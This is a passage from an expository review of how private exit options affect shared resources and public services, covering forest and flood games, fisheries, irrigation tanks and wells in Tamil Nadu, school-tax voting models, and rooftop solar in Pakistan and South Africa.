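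In the unequal groups, talking mainly changed the behaviour of the low-wage players, who cut their time in the forest by about a month. The resulting cleaner water benefited everyone, but the high-wage players gained about twice as much. Their average earnings rose by about 112 points between the last silent rounds and the last rounds with talk, compared with about 51 points for the low-wage players.

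Cardenas and colleagues could only guess at the reason. The high-wage players were already cutting less wood than their neighbours and may have felt they were doing their part. The low-wage players may have seen that moderation as a standard to live up to. The experiment had only ten high-wage players, spread across five unequal groups, so a few unusual people could have affected the averages.

The exit option worked differently here than in the private-public goods game, where the results may look like the opposite of these. The high-wage players' work took them out of the forest, but they still drank the same water as everyone else, so they had not escaped the problem. They also could not exhaust the resource before leaving, as the fisher with a lucrative offer did, because the forest was the same at the start of each round no matter how much the group had taken before. The experiment supports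 the more limited prediction that a good wage reduces use when people can take the work from the start.

Cardenas and colleagues warned that programmes to give poor villagers better private opportunities might weaken the restraint observed in their experiment. Players with a wage of 30 in equal groups did show less restraint than players with a wage of 20 in unequal groups. But these players differed both in their own wages and whether they had richer neighbours, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

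### From the games to real groups

All 1,876 groups in the 34 countries had a private option, so Malthouse and colleagues could compare rich and poor players but could not measure how much the option itself reduced cooperation. The rich contributed a smaller share of their wealth to public solutions, but richer players had also done so in earlier experiments, so this difference is not enough to show the option's effect. The clearest comparison comes from the 50 groups in Leiden, where the same people played with and without a private option.

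Using students of similar age and education makes it easier to compare countries, but students do not represent the people who run fisheries or choose schools. The stakes were also low. Players earned £5.20 on average in the 34-country experiment and €11.60 in the Leiden game with unequal wealth. The Colombian villagers earned more relative to their incomes, about a day and a half's pay at the local minimum wage.

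When an experiment sets a fixed target, one player's withdrawal often does more damage than it would to a real shared resource. If one player withdraws and the other three each pay 40 towards a target of 160, their 120 buys nothing. Three quarters of a school's budget would still pay for some teaching, and a canal with one repair left undone may still carry water. But a known target can also help a group, because each player can see how much is missing and when her payment might decide the outcome. Members of a real group may not know how much upkeep is enough until the resource fails.

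The designers of these games also made private protection infallible and usually more expensive than a fair share of joint protection. The inefficiency of going private is therefore an assumption of the games rather than a result. Some real substitutes are better value than the shared resource, particularly if its managers have neglected it. Others, such as a well fed by seepage from a shared canal, fail when the shared resource does.

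The students in the 34 countries could not talk or make promises, and they saw only their own investments and the group's total, so they could not tell who had contributed. A rich player who held back because she doubted the others could not explain this to them, and they could not reassure her. People in real groups can usually talk, and the Colombian villagers used the forest less once they could. In the unequal groups, however, only the players with low wages cut back, while those with better-paid work elsewhere spent as long in the forest as before.

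## Field studies of fisheries, pastures and irrigation

Field researchers can't set the value of an exit option as experimenters can, and usually nobody knows exactly what a fisher or a herder could have earned elsewhere. But the people they study live off the resource, deal with the same neighbours for decades, and can argue, bargain and shame one another. Accounts of single places describe how users withdrew and what happened next, and surveys of dozens of irrigation systems show whether upkeep tends to be worse where people have alternatives.

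### Large users who moved on

In most of the well-known cases, the users who withdrew had large boats or herds. Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan gathered several of these cases to motivate their two-fisher model. One is the Texas shrimp fishery, which Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap described in 1982. The fishery had too many boats, and the catch per boat was falling. The fishers as a group would have gained from a limit on catches, but the larger operators, who could take their fleets to other waters, defected from the quota schemes. Local fishers with smaller boats had to keep fishing a crowded ground without an agreement that bound the largest boats.

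But the better skippers also stood to lose from uniform quotas, so they may have defected even if they had no plans to leave. If exit explains the defections, an average skipper whose boat can travel should defect, and an excellent skipper with nowhere else to go should not. If the quotas explain them, the reverse should hold. The large operators in Texas were probably both more skilled and more mobile, so the case fits either explanation.

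In one Japanese fishery, industrial seiners, which surround fish with large nets, were more likely to deplete the stock than local fishers using hooks and lines. The seiners could move to other waters, while the local fishers' equipment limited them to a small area. But a seine net also catches far more fish than a hook, so the seiners might have depleted the stock even if they couldn't leave.

Users with efficient gear can keep to strict rules, rather than race for the fish, when their living is in one place. Baland and Platteau describe villages in southern Sri Lanka where fishers on the beach haul in nets that can catch a whole school. A fixed rota gives every net its turn at the best spots. Eight men usually own a net together, and each must work it when required. They can pass on their shares only by inheritance, so a fisher who left could not sell his. The rota divides the fish fairly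 but does not limit the catch, so it is not proof of conservation.

On the pastures of Mali and Mauritania, the owners of large herds, most of whom lived elsewhere, took much less interest than small herders in local arrangements to prevent overgrazing. Their exit option was presumably to move their herds to other pasture. The small herders could do little without the large owners' cooperation. Suppose a pasture can feed 700 cattle but carries 1,000, and absentee owners hold 600 of them. Even if the small herders sold half of their 400 animals, 800 would remain, and the pasture would continue to deteriorate.

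Peasants and herders in Senegal had used one forest lightly until the local unit of the Mouride, a Muslim organisation that farms throughout the country, replaced it with groundnuts. This cash crop soon exhausted the soil. The organisation's national leadership could then open up new land elsewhere and move the farms there, but the peasants and herders, who had counted on the forest for the long term, were left with worn-out land.

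The political scientist Elinor Ostrom attributed such cases to differences in how much people care about the future. Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan replied that people may only seem impatient because they have somewhere else to go. The Mouride leadership could have planned decades ahead for its farms as a whole and still treated any one forest as disposable.

Large landowners in western Rajasthan withdrew from the commons without moving away. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson report in *Unequal Irrigators*, a later review of the field evidence, that these landowners lost interest in looking after the shared grazing land once some of the village's grazing land had become private. They could then grow much of their own fodder or buy it in the market.

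By contrast, when princely states ruled the region, big landlords called jagirdars managed the common pastures closely. According to Baland and Platteau, the jagirdars charged grazing taxes, periodically closed parts of the pasture, appointed watchmen, fined offenders and made poorer users work on maintenance. So wealth alone did not make people indifferent to the commons. The jagirdars drew income from the shared pasture, while the later landowners had a private substitute for it. The comparison is loose, though, because the law and the balance of power in the villages had also changed.

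Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan chose their cases to illustrate a pattern, and a trawler company that looked after a fishing ground would have attracted less attention. The cases therefore show that mobile users have neglected several kinds of resource, but not how often they do so.

### Poor users who moved on

Poor people can be mobile too. Elsewhere in the Senegalese Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, Fulani refugees from Guinea overharvested trees to make charcoal for the fast-growing cities. They were more likely than other peasants to be landless, so they probably had less to lose from the destruction of the trees. In southern Burkina Faso, immigrants were more likely than other villagers to use destructive gathering methods in communal forests.

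Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson point out that these people may already have used their exit option when they left their previous home. They may have damaged the forest because they had few ties to the new place, rather than because they had somewhere better to go. Secure rights to trees or land would give a landless refugee, who has only a small stake in the forest, a reason to wait for regrowth, but similar rights would do little to keep a trawler company from leaving if it could earn more elsewhere.

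It is also unclear how much damage poor users do. One herder with three goats hardly affects a pasture, and Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson mention a study of pastoralists in which the poor had too little effect for their rule-breaking to matter. The charcoal makers had a much larger effect because they supplied a city. Its residents could cook with charcoal from one forest after another without seeing the forests.

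### Surveys of irrigation systems

A neglected canal in a single village with rich landowners may be a coincidence, so several researchers have surveyed many irrigation systems and used statistics to separate the effects of inequality, group size, caste and outside opportunities. Bardhan studied 48 communities in the south Indian state of Tamil Nadu, with an average of 53 households and little more than a third of a hectare per household. Dayton-Johnson studied 54 farmer-run systems in the Mexican state of Guanajuato, with an average of 123 households and much larger holdings. Fujita, Hayami and Kikuchi studied 46 systems in the Philippines that the government had recently handed over to their users. The table gives the measures and results as Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson report them.

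| Survey | Measure of exit options | Measure of upkeep | Result where exit options were better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bardhan, South India | Links to towns, such as buses and telephones | Condition of channels, rule-keeping, conflict over water | Worse channels, less rule-keeping, more conflict |
| Fujita, Hayami and Kikuchi, Philippines | Ratio of nonfarm to farm households | Index of maintenance rules, coordinated planting, water rotation and organised monitoring | Lower index |
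| Dayton-Johnson, Mexico | None reported | Condition of canal banks, field intakes and leaks | – |

In the Philippines, irrigation systems with relatively more nonfarm households were less likely to rotate water among fields or organise checks on whether farmers kept the rules. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson give the direction of these associations and, in most cases, whether they were statistically significant, but not their size. Channels near towns tended to be in worse repair, but the difference could have been slight or serious.

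Neither measure identifies rich people. A bus to town can take a landless labourer to a building site or a landowner to his shop, so Bardhan's result is evidence about outside opportunities in general. The Philippine measure comes closer to measuring inequality because it distinguishes families that live off farming from those that do not, but many nonfarm families may be poor. Bardhan also found weak evidence that farmers with another source of irrigation broke the water rules more often.

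Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson suspect that unequal exit options harm shared resources by weakening social pressure. Baland and Platteau describe how such pressure worked in Japanese villages between 1600 and 1867. Young men patrolled the common forests and meadows on horseback. If villagers broke the rules and showed no remorse, their neighbours stopped socialising with them, then stopped trading with them, and helped them only at funerals and in fires. Some villages made offenders wear a bright red belt so that everyone would remember to shun them. The last resort was banishment. These penalties were severe for a household that needed its neighbours, but a household with a shop in town and money to buy fuel might have tolerated them.

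The surveys give this explanation mixed support. In Mexico, canals were in worse condition when their users came from more farming communities, which makes it harder to shame a neighbour. But the number of villages in a system made no significant difference in the Philippines.

Mark Baker's study of 39 irrigation channels in the Indian state of Himachal Pradesh suggests that work outside farming does the most harm where users are already divided. He argued that more such work could put an intolerable strain on the old arrangements for managing a channel if it served several villages and castes whose members owned very different amounts of land. The arrangements could survive the same opportunities where users were alike and depended heavily on the channel.

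Inequality can also improve the upkeep of a shared resource when the wealthy depend on it. Farmers at the head of a canal get water first, and those at the tail get what is left. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson mention a system in Nepal where the richer farmers had their land at the tail. That system was in better repair than those with poorer farmers at the tail, presumably because the rich could get water only if the whole canal worked.

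More often, inequality went with worse upkeep. Shui Yan Tang compiled case studies of irrigation from around the world and found 27 in which he could judge how much family incomes differed. Users followed the rules and maintained the system well in 89 percent of the cases with small income differences, 75 percent with moderate differences and 17 percent with large ones. Tang warned against drawing strong conclusions from these figures because many of the case studies did not report income.

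The rules that users choose account for some of the effect of inequality. In Mexico, groups with more unequal landholdings were more likely to allocate water in proportion to land, as large landowners would want, and systems with this rule were maintained less well. In South India, more unequal communities were more likely to divide maintenance work in proportion to land, and communities with this rule cooperated better. The Indian elite also broke the water rules less often when they had written them, but compliance was best where farmers believed that everyone had helped to write them.

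### Private wells and village tanks

Tamil Nadu also provides the closest field case of a private substitute. The state has about 41,000 tanks, small reservoirs that store monsoon rain, mainly for rice. Villagers traditionally managed them through informal associations. Suresh Kumar and Palanisami (2020) report in *Why should farmers invest in wells when irrigation tanks underperform?* that tanks irrigated 898,000 hectares in 1970–71 but only 358,000 in 2017–18. Over the same period, the share of irrigated land that depended on wells rose from 30 to 64 percent. The total irrigated area hardly grew, so wells mostly replaced tanks and canals.

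Only about 10 to 15 percent of the farmers in tank systems own a well. Most of the others have small plots and cannot afford one. A paper by the economist Kei Kajisa, summarised by the research institute IISD (2012), likewise found that only people with high incomes could pay for a private well. The state government supplied free electricity for pumping, which made this exit option more valuable and in effect shifted part of its cost to the public. *Designing Collective Action*, which draws on fieldwork in two districts in 1980 and 2005, argues that this policy mostly benefited rich farmers, and that the unregulated spread of wells was a major reason joint irrigation management weakened.

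Kajisa, Palanisami and Sakurai (2007), in *Effects on poverty and equity of the decline in collective tank irrigation*, used village and household data from 1999 and concluded that the spread of private wells was one major reason for the decline in joint tank management. *Poverty, private property and common pool resource management* (2003), another study of South Indian tanks, reports that villagers did much less to maintain a tank when there were more private wells. Poor households contributed more than others because they depended on the tanks for more of their needs.

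In the 2003 study, a small number of wells seemed to slow the decline of the tanks, while a larger number made it worse. As on the canal, the water left behind by the first farmers to switch to wells may be worth more to their neighbours than the lost labour. As more farmers switch, those who remain have plenty of water rights but too few people to clear the channels.

A small minority of well owners can do a lot of damage if they own much of the land. Suppose 100 farmers share a tank, and the 12 who own wells stop paying for repairs. If everyone paid the same, the others' dues would rise by about 14 percent. But if farmers pay in proportion to their land and the 12 own 40 percent of it, the others' dues would rise by two thirds. Charging by land is the fairest rule while everyone needs the tank, but it also loses the most money when the largest landowners leave. Well owners can also sell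 water to their neighbours, who then need the tank less.

Kajisa and colleagues predicted that once joint management declined, rice yields would fall only for farmers without access to a well. These farmers could not make up the loss through farm labour or other work, so their income and consumption would fall too. The farmers who lost most had no exit option and had contributed most to the upkeep.

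*The Dissemination of Private Wells and Double Tragedies* (Kajisa, Palanisami and Sakurai, 2006) found that well owners pumped too much groundwater and as a result did not earn significantly higher profits from rice. They had left the tanks, a shared resource with rules, for groundwater, which was also shared but had almost none. Water seeping from tanks and flooded rice fields also refills the wells, so the owners still depended partly on the system they had stopped maintaining. Unlike private protection in the laboratory games, a well could fail, and each new well made the others less effective.

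Still, the wells met a real need. Suresh Kumar and Palanisami cite an estimate from 44 years of rainfall records that a tank fills fully in two years out of ten, runs short in five and fails in three. A well can save a crop in a dry year and may allow a second crop. They calculated that a farmer without a well forgoes about 12,400 to 12,800 rupees per hectare a year, and they recommended helping more farmers to build one. This would extend the exit option beyond the rich, much as Warren proposed for public services. But their calculation covers the gain to a single farmer. If thousands of farmers dug wells, the water table, which has already fallen dramatically, would probably fall further and reduce the gain from each well.

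### Did the wells ruin the tanks?

Suresh Kumar and Palanisami reverse the order of events described by Kajisa and colleagues. They argue that tanks fail first, because rainfall varies, silt builds up, and people build on tank beds and block the supply channels, and that farmers then dig wells to save their crops. Their statistical analysis of the whole state found that tanks did better in years with more rain, and worse as the population became denser and more land went out of farming. It found no detectable effect from the number of wells.

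This result does not rule out wells as a cause of the tanks' decline. Wells, population and built-up land all increased over the same decades, and yearly figures for a whole state can hardly separate their effects. The analysis also links the passage of time to a steady improvement in the tanks, although the area they irrigated fell by more than half, which suggests that the estimates are hard to interpret individually. Statewide figures also cannot show whether a farmer who bought a pump stopped helping to clear his village's channels. The household data in the 2003 study are better suited to that question.

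Suresh Kumar and Palanisami also studied two tanks in detail. The table shows how much of the land each tank was meant to irrigate actually received its water.

| | Pramanur | Thiruvampattu |
|---|---|---|
| Wells per hectare | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Farmers who own a well | 9% | 21% |
| Land irrigated by the tank, 1980s | 99% | 95% |
| Land irrigated by the tank, 1990s | 71% | 97% |
| Land irrigated by the tank, 2000s | 66% | 84% |

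If wells were the main cause of decline, Thiruvampattu should have done worse, but it did better. However, Pramanur receives water from a river as well as from rain, so its decline may have begun far upstream. Two tanks are also too few to support a general conclusion.

Both accounts could be true of the same village. Suppose a tank is worth 60 a year to a farmer and a well is worth 50, so nobody digs. Several dry years then reduce the tank's value to 40, and the farmers who can afford wells dig them and stop helping with repairs to the tank. When the rains return, the tank is worth only 30, but it would have recovered to 60 if they had kept repairing it. A researcher who arrives then will find many wells and a poor tank, and will need to know the order of events to see that the drought led farmers to dig wells and that the tank was neglected afterward.

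The town links in Bardhan's survey raise the same difficulty. People who live beside a failing canal look for work in town, and a bus company may start a service for them. The bus service would then be a result of the bad canal rather than its cause. To rule this out, researchers need exit options that improved for reasons unrelated to the resource. For wells, they might use the arrival of cheap electricity in some villages before others, but electricity also brings new jobs.

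More recent work supports one step in the argument against the wells. Sathiyamoorthy, Kajisa and Sakurai (2023) measured the performance of tanks in 100 villages in Tamil Nadu at two points in time, using satellite images rather than people's opinions of their tank. They found that tanks performed better where the community helped manage them. If wells reduce participation, as the 2003 study found, they should therefore harm the tanks. But the 2023 result does not itself show that wells reduce participation, and people may also be more willing to help manage a tank that still holds water.

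Another problem is that people choose whether to belong to a group. Baland and Platteau warn that many surveys treat a group's size and make-up as given, although both may result from users' earlier decisions. Suppose the ten richest farmers left a canal years ago, and the thirty who remain are equally poor and look after it well. A survey would record a small, equal group with a good canal and miss the ten departures.

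Some groups disappear before anyone can survey them. In Tang's collection, community-run systems sometimes did well even when their users were socially divided, while divided systems under government agencies all did badly. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson suggest that the divided communities that failed had already lost their systems, whereas agencies still list canals that perform badly. If wells or jobs in town destroyed some systems, surveys of the survivors will underestimate the harm. Reverse causation leads to overestimates, because exit options appear to have caused failures that came first.

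The Mexican survey avoids part of this problem. Agrarian reform had frozen the distribution of land there, so the state of the canals could not have changed how equally land was held. Exit options are rarely so fixed. Migration is especially hard to interpret, since Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson expect it to help if those who leave care least about the future, and to hurt if a village loses workers it cannot afford to replace. Baland and Platteau recommended adding detailed case studies that follow individual households and reconstruct past events. In a tank village, such a study could establish whether farmers stopped clearing the channels before or after they bought pumps.

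## Public services with private alternatives: voting models and data

Parents who choose a private school usually have to keep paying taxes for the public one, unlike players who bought private protection in the laboratory flood game. Their departure leaves the same money for fewer pupils, but they can still vote, and may vote to lower the tax.

### The rich and the poor against the middle

Suppose five households each have one child in the public school. They all pay the same school tax and set it by majority vote. From poorest to richest, they want a tax of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The vote settles on 4, the median, because three households would oppose any increase or decrease. The budget is 20, or 4 per pupil.

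The richest household then sends its child to a private school and wants a tax of 0. The five preferred taxes are now 0, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the median falls to 3 and the budget to 15. The four remaining pupils get 3.75 each. If the budget had stayed at 20, they would have got 5 each. A tax of 3.2 would raise 16 and give them the same 4 each as before, so they lose only if the tax falls below 3.2.

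Epple and Romano (1996), in *Ends against the middle*, built a general model of votes in which a majority decides the quality of a public service and anyone can buy a private version instead. In one of the two cases they identified, the voter with the median income is decisive. In the other, the decisive voter has an income below the median. The rich, who buy privately, then vote with the poor against middle-income households, who use the public service and want it to be better.

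Voting on school spending depends heavily on how income affects what people want from public schools. If everyone pays the same percentage of income in tax, an improvement costs richer families more, but they also tend to want better schooling. Epple and Romano (2012), in *On The Political Economy Of Educational Vouchers*, assume that the desire for better schooling outweighs the higher cost, so support for spending rises with income among families who use public schools. They cite evidence for this assumption, and with realistic numbers their model produces the coalition of rich and poor.

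A private alternative can also make the vote unstable. Suppose a rich family's first choice is a high tax and excellent public schools. If it can't have that, it will buy private schooling, so it prefers no tax to a moderate one. A middle-income family prefers a moderate tax, then a high one, then none. A poor family prefers no tax, then a moderate one, then a high one. The high tax beats no tax because the rich and middle-income families vote for it. No tax beats the moderate tax because the rich and poor families prefer it. The moderate tax beats the high one because the middle-income and poor families prefer it. Every option loses to another, so the result depends on the order of the votes.

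The example with five households assumes that the other four want the same tax as before. But once the richest child has left, each unit of tax provides 1.25 units of spending per pupil. If the four families wanted only the same quality as before, they would now ask for taxes of 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4. The vote would set the tax at 2.4, and spending per pupil would be only 3. If the decisive household instead responded to the better bargain by accepting a tax above 3.2, the remaining pupils would gain.

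Who leaves also matters, because exit changes the vote only when it turns supporters of higher spending into opponents. If the household that wanted a tax of 2 had moved its child to a cheap religious school, the median would have stayed at 4 and the remaining pupils would have got 5 each.

### When the remaining pupils gain

Besley and Coate (1991), in *Public provision of private goods and the redistribution of income*, saw exit by the rich as a way to redistribute income. A family that dislikes the public school can't easily buy a few better hours of teaching, so it has to either accept the school or leave. If mainly rich households opt out, the public schools become a transfer to less wealthy people, as *Public Provision of a Private Good as a Constrained Efficient Outcome* (2016) summarises the argument. In the example with the budget fixed at 20, the richest household pays 4 for a school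 it does not use, and each of the others gets schooling worth 5 for a tax of 4.

De la Croix and Doepke (2009), in *To Segregate or to Integrate*, found that the public school budget holds up well enough after wealthy families leave if politicians respond to all voters. In their model, a voter becomes gradually more likely to support a party as its offer improves. Parties therefore weigh the gains and losses of all voters instead of courting only the median one, so families who still use public schools keep their influence even when they are outvoted on the tax.

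Let *N* be the share of children in public schools, and let *k* measure how much parents care about having children and educating them well. The tax rate is then *kN*/(1 + *kN*), and spending per pupil is proportional to 1/(1 + *kN*). De la Croix and Doepke's numerical example implies a *k* of 0.22. If a fifth of the children leave a fully public system, the tax rate falls from 18 to 15 percent and total spending falls by about 17 percent, but spending per remaining pupil rises by nearly 4 percent. With fewer children to teach, the state needs less tax, which leaves people more money and makes a little extra spending on each pupil less of a burden.

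The result changes if the rich have more political power. Suppose only people above a certain income can vote. If all these voters use private schools, they spend nothing on public ones, which gives every family a reason to go private. If they all use public schools, they fund them well and nobody wants to leave. In an example where the poorest 20 percent have no political power, de la Croix and Doepke found equilibria with 0, 30 and 100 percent of children in public schools. Two countries with the same incomes could therefore end up with very different school systems.

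Something similar can happen under simple majority rule, even when everyone has a vote. If the three richest of the five households go private, they form a majority for a tax of 0, and the public school closes. In De la Croix and Doepke's model, the parties would keep it open because they would still want the support of the other two households. The two models differ in how much weight they give an outvoted minority, and real governments probably fall in between.

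The quality of public schools also depends on whether parents or the government decides first. De la Croix and Doepke assume that parents choose a school before the government sets the budget, which is plausible if the budget changes every year and parents have bought a house near the school. If the government commits first, it offers lower quality wherever some families use private schools, because better public schools would attract some of those children back and taxpayers would have to pay for them.

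Families who stay in public schools can gain by paying others to leave. A voucher for private schooling saves public money on each child who switches if it costs less than a place in a public school, but the state must also give it to families already using private schools. In 2000, only 30 percent of California's voters supported a voucher of $4,000, about half of what the state's public schools spent per pupil. Each child who switched would have saved about as much as each child already in a private school would have cost, so the plan would have helped public-school pupils only if more children switched than were already in private schools.

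Epple and Romano's 2012 model likewise predicts no voucher when incomes are spread as widely as in the United States. It predicts a voucher with the narrower spreads of Denmark and of Douglas County, Colorado, both of which had adopted vouchers. Epple and Romano do not claim to explain these decisions, since the model includes only taxes and spending.

Spending per pupil also leaves out much of what a school loses when pupils leave. Wilson points out that able pupils make a school better by raising its results. When they go, the school loses that contribution and, as Hirschman feared, their parents' complaints. Labaree, in *The Problem of Public Schools in a Liberal Democracy*, adds that an American school district may not lose money in proportion to the pupils who leave. This protects the remaining pupils, but it also shields managers from the financial effects of the departures, as the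 treasury shielded the managers of Nigeria's railway.

### Evidence from school spending

De la Croix and Doepke compared American states using the 2000 census. In states where more families used private schools, public school spending per inhabitant was barely lower (the correlation was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero). A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Spending per public-school pupil was clearly higher in these states (0.52), and so was teachers' pay (0.57).

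These figures fit the view that exit leaves more money for each remaining pupil, but they are simple correlations at one point in time. Richer states may have both more private schools and better-paid teachers, and high local wages would raise spending per pupil without improving the teaching. The influence may also run in the other direction, since poor public schools give families a reason to leave. Among about 311,600 households with children in school, the same study found that richer ones were more likely to use private schools, but income made almost no difference in the states that spent the most per pupil.

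International comparisons are less encouraging for public schools. Among 31 countries, those with more income inequality in 1970 relied more on private money for education in 1998 (correlation 0.44). De la Croix and Doepke also grouped 158 countries by political freedom, using figures from 1970 to 2002. The freest countries spent an average of 4.96 percent of national income on public education, compared with 4.07 percent in the least free. Spending also varied much more among the least free countries (a variance of 8.33, compared with 3.08 among the freest). The model predicts this pattern because a rich elite may use either public or private schools. But unfree countries also differ from one another in wealth and in what they call public education, so this is weak evidence about private schooling.

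*Income Inequality, the Median Voter, and the Support for Public Education* tracks American school districts from 1970 to 2000 and attributes 12 to 22 percent of the growth in local school spending to rising inequality. When the rich get richer, they pay a larger share of the tax, so better schools cost the median voter less. For example, if a district's average income rises from $60,000 to $75,000 while its median stays at $50,000, the amount a median household pays for each dollar spent per household falls from 83 cents to 67 cents.

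Following the same districts over time is more convincing than comparing states once, because differences between districts that don't change over time cancel out. The study does not isolate the effect of private enrolment, though, and shows only that more inequality need not mean less spending on public schools, even where rich families can leave. *Inequality and education funding*, by Arcalean and Schiopu, offers one way to reconcile the conflicting results. Its model predicts that more inequality lowers spending per pupil in poor areas, where it increases public school enrolment, and raises spending per pupil in rich areas, where it reduces enrolment.

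Two California referenda in 2000 allowed a more direct test of the coalition between rich and poor. School districts needed two thirds of the vote to borrow money for buildings and repay it through higher property taxes. In March, 48.7 percent of voters supported lowering the requirement to 50 percent. In November, 53.3 percent supported lowering it to 55 percent. Brunner and Ross (2009), in *Is the Median Voter Decisive?*, examined how each district's support changed between the two votes.

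If richer people always want more school spending, the decisive voter has the median income under a 50 percent rule and is at the 45th income percentile under a 55 percent rule. The change in support between the two rules should then depend on the income gap between these two voters. Brunner and Ross found that it did, but the gap between the 40th and 35th percentiles predicted the change better, and once they included it, the gap between the 50th and 45th added no predictive power. The decisive voter therefore seems to be poorer than the median, as Epple and Romano's model implies.

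However, private schools can explain only a small part of this. About 11 percent of California's households with school-age children had a child in private school, or about 3 percent of all households. Rich families with a child in private school made up well under 2 percent of all households. If 2 percent of voters switched from wanting high spending to wanting none, the decisive voter would move from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. By comparison, one departure in the five-household example switched a fifth of the electorate.

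Brunner and Ross found that voters aged 45 or over without school-age children were a more important group. They used this group to represent voters with weak demand for public services, and their model implies that these voters wanted about 45 percent less than others. Many had probably used the public schools in the past and no longer needed them. The same coalition can therefore form without anyone buying a private substitute.

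### Do people who go private turn against public services?

Surveys can separate people's views by income, whereas elections combine the views of those who use private services with everyone else's. *The Welfare State with Private Alternatives* (Busemeyer and Iversen 2020) uses a 2006 survey covering up to 20 rich countries, along with a model that shows what to look for in the data. In the model, everyone gets the same public benefit, paid for by a tax proportional to income. If α is the value people put on the benefit relative to ordinary consumption, then without a private alternative everyone wants a tax rate of α/(1 + α), whatever their income. The rich pay more for the benefit, but they also want more of it, and the two effects cancel out.

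Now let a person spend a share *p* of income on a private version, and let *r* be that person's income divided by the average. The preferred tax rate becomes

(α − *p*(α + *r*))/(1 + α).

If α is 1, everyone wants a tax of 50 percent when there is no private spending on the service. If everyone spends a tenth of their income on it privately, someone with an average income wants 40 percent and someone with twice that income wants 35 percent. The richer person gets twice as much private service for the same share of income, so she needs less from the state. In the full model, people also choose how much to buy privately, and those who buy any want no tax at all.

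This prediction reverses the usual argument about how to keep the rich supporting the welfare state. If everyone depends on the state, well-off people should prefer benefits they also receive and resent those reserved for the poor. Once they have private schools, pensions and health insurance, a small benefit for the poor costs them less than one for everyone. It also protects them if they lose their money, which private insurers rarely do. Busemeyer and Iversen report that their survey data support the prediction. Rich and poor people disagreed less about public provision in countries that aimed their benefits at the poor.

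Busemeyer and Iversen argued in *The politics of opting out* (2014) that private education can spread by itself. A few very rich families will pay for it whatever others do. If enough families follow, taxes may fall and the quality gap between public and private schools may grow, which makes leaving easier and more tempting for the next group. Countries can therefore settle at either a mostly public system or one with a large private share, with a tipping point in between. Busemeyer and Iversen expected richer people to support education spending more than poorer people do in mostly public systems, and less than poorer people do where the private share is large.

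Other surveys disagree about how strong these effects are. According to Busemeyer and Iversen's review, a Swedish study by Anna Bendz found that people who had used private options in public services became more supportive of further privatisation. Arvid Lindh's comparison of countries found more support for market provision where private social spending was higher. But Jonas Edlund's work on Sweden and a Spanish study by Inés Calzada and Eloísa del Pino found little sign that privatisation builds support for more privatisation, and public provision remained popular in both countries.

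A survey taken at one time cannot show whether private services weaken support for public ones or whether voters who already favoured the market elected governments that expanded private services. A better test would follow the same families before and after a new private school opened nearby.

Some of the disagreement may depend on whether the private option supplements the public service or replaces it. A parent who pays for a tutor still needs the public school, while a family that leaves the school altogether has much less reason to care about it. Epple and Romano (1996), in *Public Provision of Private Goods*, modelled services that people can supplement privately. They found that a majority prefers public provision with private extras to a purely public or purely private system, and that total spending is higher under the mixed system.

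### When leaving raises the price

English schools get funding according to how many pupils they have, so when a pupil leaves, the school's budget falls without any vote. Suppose a school with five pupils receives 4 for each of them and spends 5 on its building. That leaves 15 for teaching, or 3 per pupil. If one pupil leaves, the school receives 16, but the building still costs 5, so teaching money falls to 11, or 2.75 for each remaining pupil.

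An electricity grid has the same problem on a larger scale, because its wires cost about as much whether customers use them a lot or a little. Suppose a grid has fixed costs of 1,000 and sells 100 units of electricity, so it must charge 10 per unit to cover them. If customers who used 30 units install solar panels and stop buying, the remaining customers must pay 14.3 per unit, an increase of 43 percent.

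If each unit also requires fuel that costs 6, the full price rises from 16 to 20.3. A customer who could produce her own solar power for 18 per unit would have stayed at the old price but leaves at the new one, which raises the price again. Each unit she produces saves the grid only 6 in fuel, so her switch costs society a net 12 per unit. She still gains because the grid price she avoids includes a share of the fixed costs.

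Most solar owners don't disconnect. They still need the grid at night and often sell it their surplus during the day. Under net metering, the company subtracts the units an owner sends to the grid from the units he draws. He receives the full 16 for a unit that saves only 6 in fuel, and other customers pay the difference. This is closer to free riding than to exit, because he still depends on wires he no longer pays for.

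### Solar power in Pakistan and South Africa

Pakistan is close to this example. It has more power stations than it needs and must pay many of them whether or not they run. Expensive grid power and cheap Chinese panels led households and firms to switch to solar, and the country imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024.

In March 2025 the government reported that the capacity of solar systems with net metering had grown from 321 megawatts in 2021 to 4,124 by the end of 2024. The systems belonged to about 283,000 customers, less than 1 percent of all electricity customers. About 80 percent of these owners lived in nine large cities, many in wealthy areas. The government estimated that they had shifted 159 billion rupees of costs onto other customers. It was arguing for a tariff change at the time, and the estimate depends on how much electricity the owners would have bought from the grid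 without panels.

That month, a cabinet committee approved a plan to cut the price paid to new owners for surplus power from 27 to 10 rupees per unit, but the full cabinet sent it back for more consultation. The June budget added a 10 percent sales tax on imported panels. In February 2026 the electricity regulator replaced net metering with net billing, under which owners pay the full retail price for the power they draw and receive much less for the power they supply. This reduces the subsidy from other customers, but it also gives owners a reason to buy batteries, use their own surplus and buy even less from the grid.

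Grid prices in Pakistan have fallen as well as risen. In April 2025 the government cut the household price by about 7.4 rupees per unit, partly because it had renegotiated contracts with power stations. The fixed costs in the example cannot change, but a government can sometimes make power station owners bear some of them.

In South Africa, households and firms that could afford solar panels and batteries installed them mainly because the state utility, Eskom, imposed rolling blackouts for years. Eskom's estimates of rooftop solar capacity rose from about 1 gigawatt in 2022 to more than 6 gigawatts in 2025. While power was short, each new rooftop system left more electricity for everyone else. The long run of blackouts ended in 2024, but the panels remained, and Eskom had lost the sales they replaced.

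In April 2025 Eskom lowered its charge per unit for many households and raised their fixed monthly charges, so that people with solar panels would pay more towards the grid. Its average prices still rose by about 12.7 percent that month and by about 8.8 percent in April 2026. Solar power can explain only part of these increases, because Eskom also had large debts, old power stations and municipalities that did not pay their bills. The evidence from the two countries shows that wealthier customers can leave fast enough to make governments and utilities change their tariffs, but not how much of the price increase for poorer customers those departures caused.

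### How well compulsory payment protects a service

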